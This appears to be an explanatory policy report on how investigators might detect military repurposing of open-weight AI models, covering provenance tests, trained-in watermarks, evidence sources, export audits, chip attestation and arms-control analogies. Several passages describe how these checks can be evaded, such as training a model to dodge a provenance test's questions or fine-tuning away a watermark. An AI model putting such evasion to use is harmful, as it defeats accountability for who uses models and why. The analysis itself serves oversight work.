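A tester often can't get a model's weights and can only ask it questions, for example when a reseller offers it as an online chatbot or a contractor sells it as part of a finished product.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for whether one model was derived from another. The test feeds random snippets of text to the suspect model and its possible parent, and counts how often both continue with the same word. Some agreement is normal because all language models learn similar patterns, so the test also counts how often the suspect agrees with several unrelated models. It reports a relation only if agreement with the possible parent is significantly higher than with any of them. On more than 600 models, it found 80 to 90 per cent of the derivatives, and 90 to 95 per cent of the relations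 it reported were real. The largest of those models had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have.

A newer test, Stemma, looks for mistakes that a suspect model shares with its possible parent. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) gave the possible parent 3,000 multiple-choice questions, with the options in several orders. They kept 40 questions on which it consistently gave a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom gave, then put those to the suspect. In one example, a fine-tuned version of a Qwen model repeated 39 of its parent's 40 choices, while an unrelated model repeated 10.

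Across 770 pairs drawn from 56 models, Stemma caught 87.8 per cent of the related pairs and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the others. Four older tests, including Nikolić and colleagues', caught between 7 and 19 per cent of the related pairs. The lowest figure, 7 per cent, was for the method from *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025), although that paper had reported 95.6 per cent in one setting.

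Much of that collapse came from a difference in formatting. Many of the suspects received their questions in a chat format, while the older tests had often recorded the parent's behaviour on plain text. When the Stemma team used plain text throughout, the best of the older tests caught 82 per cent and Stemma caught 90. The older tests are therefore still useful, but ordinary changes to how a service presents its model can defeat them.

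None of these figures accounts for deliberate evasion. Stemma's questions come mostly from one public set, and a supplier who knew that could train its model to answer them differently. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) also warn that some origin tests are open to false claims, in which an accuser manufactures a match between unrelated models. Stemma's developers say that nobody should take enforcement action on its score alone.

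### Marks placed in the weights

A developer can also put in a deliberate trace instead of looking for accidental ones. The best-known kind is a statistical mark in the text a model writes. Before the model chooses each word, its software uses a secret key to sort the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and makes the green ones slightly more likely. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 words should contain about 50 green words, with a standard deviation of about 6. A text with 80 is nearly five standard deviations above that, so anyone with the key can be fairly sure that the marked model wrote it.

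The developer of a closed model can use separate software to add a watermark as the model generates text. Users of an open-weight model would switch that software off, so the developer has to train the watermark into the weights, where later training can weaken it. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) watermarked a Llama model and then fine-tuned it on mathematics or German. Before fine-tuning, their detector caught about 98 per cent of the model's texts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Afterwards, it caught 15 to 25 per cent of texts on the subject of the fine-tuning and 28 to 40 per cent of other texts.

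Military derivatives are harder to trace because the watermark fades most in the kind of text that whoever converted the model wanted it to produce. *OpenStamp* (2026) similarly reports that its own watermark stayed strong in news-like text after the model was fine-tuned on instructions, but weakened when the model answered instructions.

Compressing a model or averaging it with another damages a watermark less than fine-tuning does, though studies disagree about how much. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) found that compression hardly affected the watermarks it tested. In *MarkTune* (2025), compression cut detection from 96 per cent to 75, and averaging cut it to 58. Scharff and colleagues made their watermark more durable by simulating averaging during training, which raised detection by a mean of 25 percentage points. This is useful because users had posted more than 40,000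 averaged models on Hugging Face, but it does not address the damage from fine-tuning.

A mark also works only if the developer adds it and someone with the key can examine the model's text. Casper and colleagues found no mention of marks or other tracing methods in the technical reports of the popular open models they checked. Even if Alibaba marked every Qwen model, the summaries that a staff officer generates on a sealed network would not reach anyone with the key.

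### What a derivative is for

An investigator who has a derivative's weights and knows which model it came from can subtract the original model's weights to find what fine-tuning changed. The result is another very large set of numbers, with no labels to show whether the fine-tuning was for a use such as artillery or nursing.

Chen and colleagues compared the directions in which each part of a network acts most strongly. This let them distinguish models derived from the same base model that had been trained on different amounts of data or with different methods. An investigator might therefore learn that somebody had trained a model heavily, and roughly how, but not what data they had used.

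An investigator can learn more by running the model. If a derivative answers questions about a particular howitzer much better than its parent does, it was presumably trained on the howitzer's manual. Asking for something the original model refuses can show within minutes whether someone has removed the safeguards. Vision models are sometimes even easier to check, because many include a list of the objects they recognise. A list that includes "self-propelled gun" strongly suggests military use, though a careful developer would replace the names with numbers.

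But a model's military knowledge is weak evidence of its purpose. Military historians, game studios and news organisations have reasons to want a model with specialist knowledge of artillery, and an army may use one without it. A unit can leave the public model unchanged and attach the relevant pages of the manual to each question, so its copy of the weights would be identical to one a student downloaded.

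### Rare cases among many models

Suppose someone nevertheless built a test for military purpose that catches 99 per cent of military derivatives and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of other models. If a repository ran it on 100,000 models, of which 100 were military, the test would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900, so about ten out of eleven flags would be wrong.

The problem arises because the target is rare, and the same error rates work much better when the target is common. The table also includes this calculation for origin tests, using Stemma's results. According to Gomes, Hugging Face held more than two million public models by 2025, and the table counts 100,000 of them as derivatives of Qwen.

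| Search, with 1% false alarms | Real cases | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 models for military purpose | 100 | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 2 million models for Qwen origin | 100,000 | 87,800 | 19,000 | 82% |
| The 770 pairs in Stemma's trial | 98 | 86 | 7 | 92% |

The false-alarm rate in the military search would have to fall to about one in 9,000 for nine in ten flags to be correct. A second test with the same accuracy and entirely independent mistakes would cut the 999 false flags to about 10 and lose only one real case. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though, because both tests are likely to wrongly flag a model trained for an artillery game.

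Checking a whole repository is also slow. Stemma takes about 38 seconds to compare a suspect with one possible parent, so two million comparisons would take a single machine almost two and a half years, and longer if many of the models were large. A big company could afford enough machines, but Casper and colleagues consider tracing across a whole repository currently impractical, since each model may have many possible parents and thousands of new models can arrive in a day. Existing methods also work poorly on models blended from several others.

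A search of a repository also finds only the military models that somebody chose to publish, and these may be the least important.

### Evidence of who is using a model

Nearly everything known about military repurposing has come from people and documents, with no test of a model involved. The main sources differ in what they show and in who can cut them off:

| Evidence | Most useful for | Who can withhold it |
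|---|---|---|
| Research papers | The base model, the training data and the authors' institutions | The authors or their censors |
| Tenders | A unit's stated purpose, with a date | The military |
| Patents | A design and its owner | The applicant, by keeping it secret |
| Recovered hardware | Use in the field | Nobody, once an enemy has it |
| Whistleblowers | Purpose and actual use | The employer, through fear of punishment |

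Papers are the best evidence of a model's origin, because researchers name the model they started from. ChatBIT's descent from Llama might never have become known if its developers hadn't reported it. Tenders are better evidence of a model's purpose. CSET calls the Chinese military's requests strikingly explicit and thinks the detail probably reflects an effort to reach commercial suppliers outside the traditional defence industry. A unit that wants bids from small software firms has to tell them what it needs. Patents are weaker evidence than either papers or tenders.

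Recovered hardware is the only source on the list that the user can't suppress by keeping quiet. If investigators could read the storage of a downed drone, they would have the weights of its vision model and could compare them with public models, just as others have traced a missile's chips back through distributors. However, somebody would have to adapt the origin tests described above, which were designed for language models, and a careful maker would encrypt the storage. Enemies often capture drones but rarely capture headquarters servers, so this evidence is thinnest for the most common military uses of language models.

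An insider can reveal that a system is in daily use and what its users do with it, which no document shows. In 2018, objections from Google employees helped expose the company's work on Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said it was providing open-source software. Its employees could sign petitions and talk to reporters, but a Chinese engineer who described a military system to a foreigner would risk prosecution for espionage. None of the Chinese cases came to light through a comparable disclosure.

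A government can stop publishing, and there are some signs that China is restricting access to information. In April 2023 CNKI, the country's main database of academic writing, cut off many foreign subscribers' access to its theses and conference papers. Military procurement notices have remained available, however. Those collected by investigators for two House committees run to 10 July 2026, more than a year and a half after the publicity about ChatBIT, and still name DeepSeek and Qwen. There seems to be no count of such notices over time, so a gradual decline could have gone unnoticed.

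If the military stopped publishing these notices, it would have more trouble reaching the private firms without state ownership that won many of its AI contracts. A less disruptive precaution would be to keep publishing but leave out revealing details, for example by asking for "a domestic large model" instead of DeepSeek. Foreign analysts would then learn less from each tender. If fewer notices included such details, analysts couldn't easily tell whether the military had lost interest or become more careful. CSET recommends sustained monitoring of these sources, which would at least make such a change visible.

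### End-use checks and audits

Governments have more formal ways of checking on exported goods, such as the end-use check. Officials visit the buyer, look for the item at the address on the licence, compare serial numbers, ask who operates it and see whether the work fits the stated purpose. The buyer's government can prevent a check, but since October 2022 the United States has been able to respond after 60 days by putting the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes trade with the buyer harder.

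Officials can use a visit of this kind to confirm that a machine tool is still in the factory that ordered it. Finding a licensed model on the buyer's server would prove almost nothing, because a second copy could be anywhere. Officials could ask to see how the buyer uses the copy on the server, but a buyer who had given another copy to the army would readily show them the civilian one.

Auditing the exporter is more promising. With legal access to a company's systems, investigators can recover deleted files, read the logs of who downloaded which weights, and match a file's digital fingerprint with the one on the licence. They can also read staff messages about the customer, which are often the best evidence of what the customer wanted. SIPRI points out that exporters must manage data and access properly to comply. Auditors depend on the resulting records, and can't trace the weights if the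 firm let every engineer copy them to a laptop.

Such audits can cover a firm that sells converted models, but not an army that fine-tunes models itself. Auditors also lack a clear standard. SIPRI notes that states still haven't agreed, after many years of discussion, which military and security uses of AI are dangerous enough to need especially strict export controls. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are the exception, because treaties already cover them.

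### Chips that attest to what they run

Attestation would rely on the chip instead of the company's records. Before a job starts, the chip calculates a short digital fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware. An outside party checks the signature and looks up the fingerprint in a list. Cloud customers already use a version of this to confirm that a remote server is running the program they sent.

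Gomes proposes using this technique to control open-weight models. Chips would log training runs, and a chip that couldn't prove what it was running would have its computing power limited. He cites FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) as one such design. The advantage is that people could still download weights freely, since the checks would happen wherever they used a large amount of computing power.

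The list of known fingerprints is the weak point in detecting repurposing. An unaltered Qwen model would produce the same known fingerprint whether a hospital or a military brigade was running it. A fine-tuned version would produce a fingerprint not on the list, but so would every harmless derivative. The chip's log could link the new file to its parent model, which would establish its origin far more reliably than any statistical test, but its purpose and user would remain unknown unless the owner declared them truthfully.

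A limit on unattested work would also have to be very low to catch fine-tuning like ChatBIT's, which one old server chip can repeat in about nine hours. Gomes acknowledges that existing chips lack these features, that attestation is difficult at scale and that it raises civil liberties questions. He also concedes that no single layer of control covers every threat. The scheme looks more useful for monitoring very large training runs than for finding conversions.

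Cryptographers are working on a related idea called proof of training, which would let a developer prove how it had trained a model without revealing the data. The developer could prove, for instance, that it had left out a certain kind of document. Casper and colleagues report that the method still takes too much computation to be practical for models of realistic size. Like attestation, it serves people who want to show that they have followed a rule, which an army converting a model in secret would not want to do.

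### What nuclear inspectors can count

Gomes also wants an international body that would do for AI something like what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear power. The agency's inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. The core of the method is bookkeeping:

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

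If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure 82, then 8 kilograms are missing, which the agency treats as enough for a bomb. Measurements have errors, so inspectors also use cameras, seals and dust samples.

Comparing opening and closing stocks works for plutonium because plutonium that leaves the plant is no longer there. A company that holds one copy of a model and secretly sends ten to an army still holds one copy, so the missing quantity is always zero. Dust sampling and seals wouldn't detect the transfer either, because copying a file leaves no dust and doesn't break a seal on the server.

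Making plutonium or enriched uranium also takes large, specialised plants, so inspectors have a limited number of places to watch, whereas fine-tuning can be done in any office. Data-centre chips are the closest AI equivalent of nuclear material, because inspectors can count them and each chip can be in only one place at a time. Counting them might support an agreement on training very large models, but a single server that inspectors missed is enough to convert a released model.

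Even the nuclear monitoring system works least well in the cases most like the problem with AI. The IAEA asks many countries to report exports of listed nuclear equipment and uses the reports to look for secret programmes. The reports are little help in detecting a state that assembles its equipment from unlisted parts bought on the open market, as Russia has done for its drones.

Inspecting AI models also differs politically from inspecting nuclear programs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most of its members from making nuclear weapons, so inspectors know what counts as a breach. No treaty bans armies from using language models, and the countries with the best models also have the most to hide from inspectors.

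### Rules on use and the UN decision

Another approach is to regulate the use rather than the model. The Chemical Weapons Convention works partly this way. Its ban depends on the purpose, whatever the chemical, so members may make chlorine to treat drinking water but not to gas people. Investigators have collected evidence of forbidden use at the sites of attacks in Syria. The convention also lets any member demand an inspection of another at short notice, though no member has ever done so.

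According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft the rules, and the conference left open whether they will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blames opposition from both countries for the lack of a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

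A rule of this kind could spare investigators the hardest questions. If it required a person to approve each target, they wouldn't need to establish whether a drone's vision model came from a public download or a secret laboratory, or whether anyone had fine-tuned it. It would also give export officials one of the standards that SIPRI says they lack. SIPRI suggests integration into fully autonomous weapons as an example of an end use that should trigger controls.

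Proving a breach would still be difficult. The same drone may be able to attack with or without an operator's approval, depending on a software setting, and the wreck may not show which setting was in use. Some cases would be clearer, because a drone built without a radio or cable link can't have had an operator approving its target after launch. In other cases, investigators would need the drone's or the operator's records, which an army at war is unlikely to hand over. The conference's parent treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, has no inspectors who could demand them.

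The rule would also cover only a small part of military repurposing. Released language models are best at translating intercepted messages, planning supplies and summarising intelligence, none of which involves choosing targets. A system that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve might technically comply with the rule, even if the officer approved every one within seconds.
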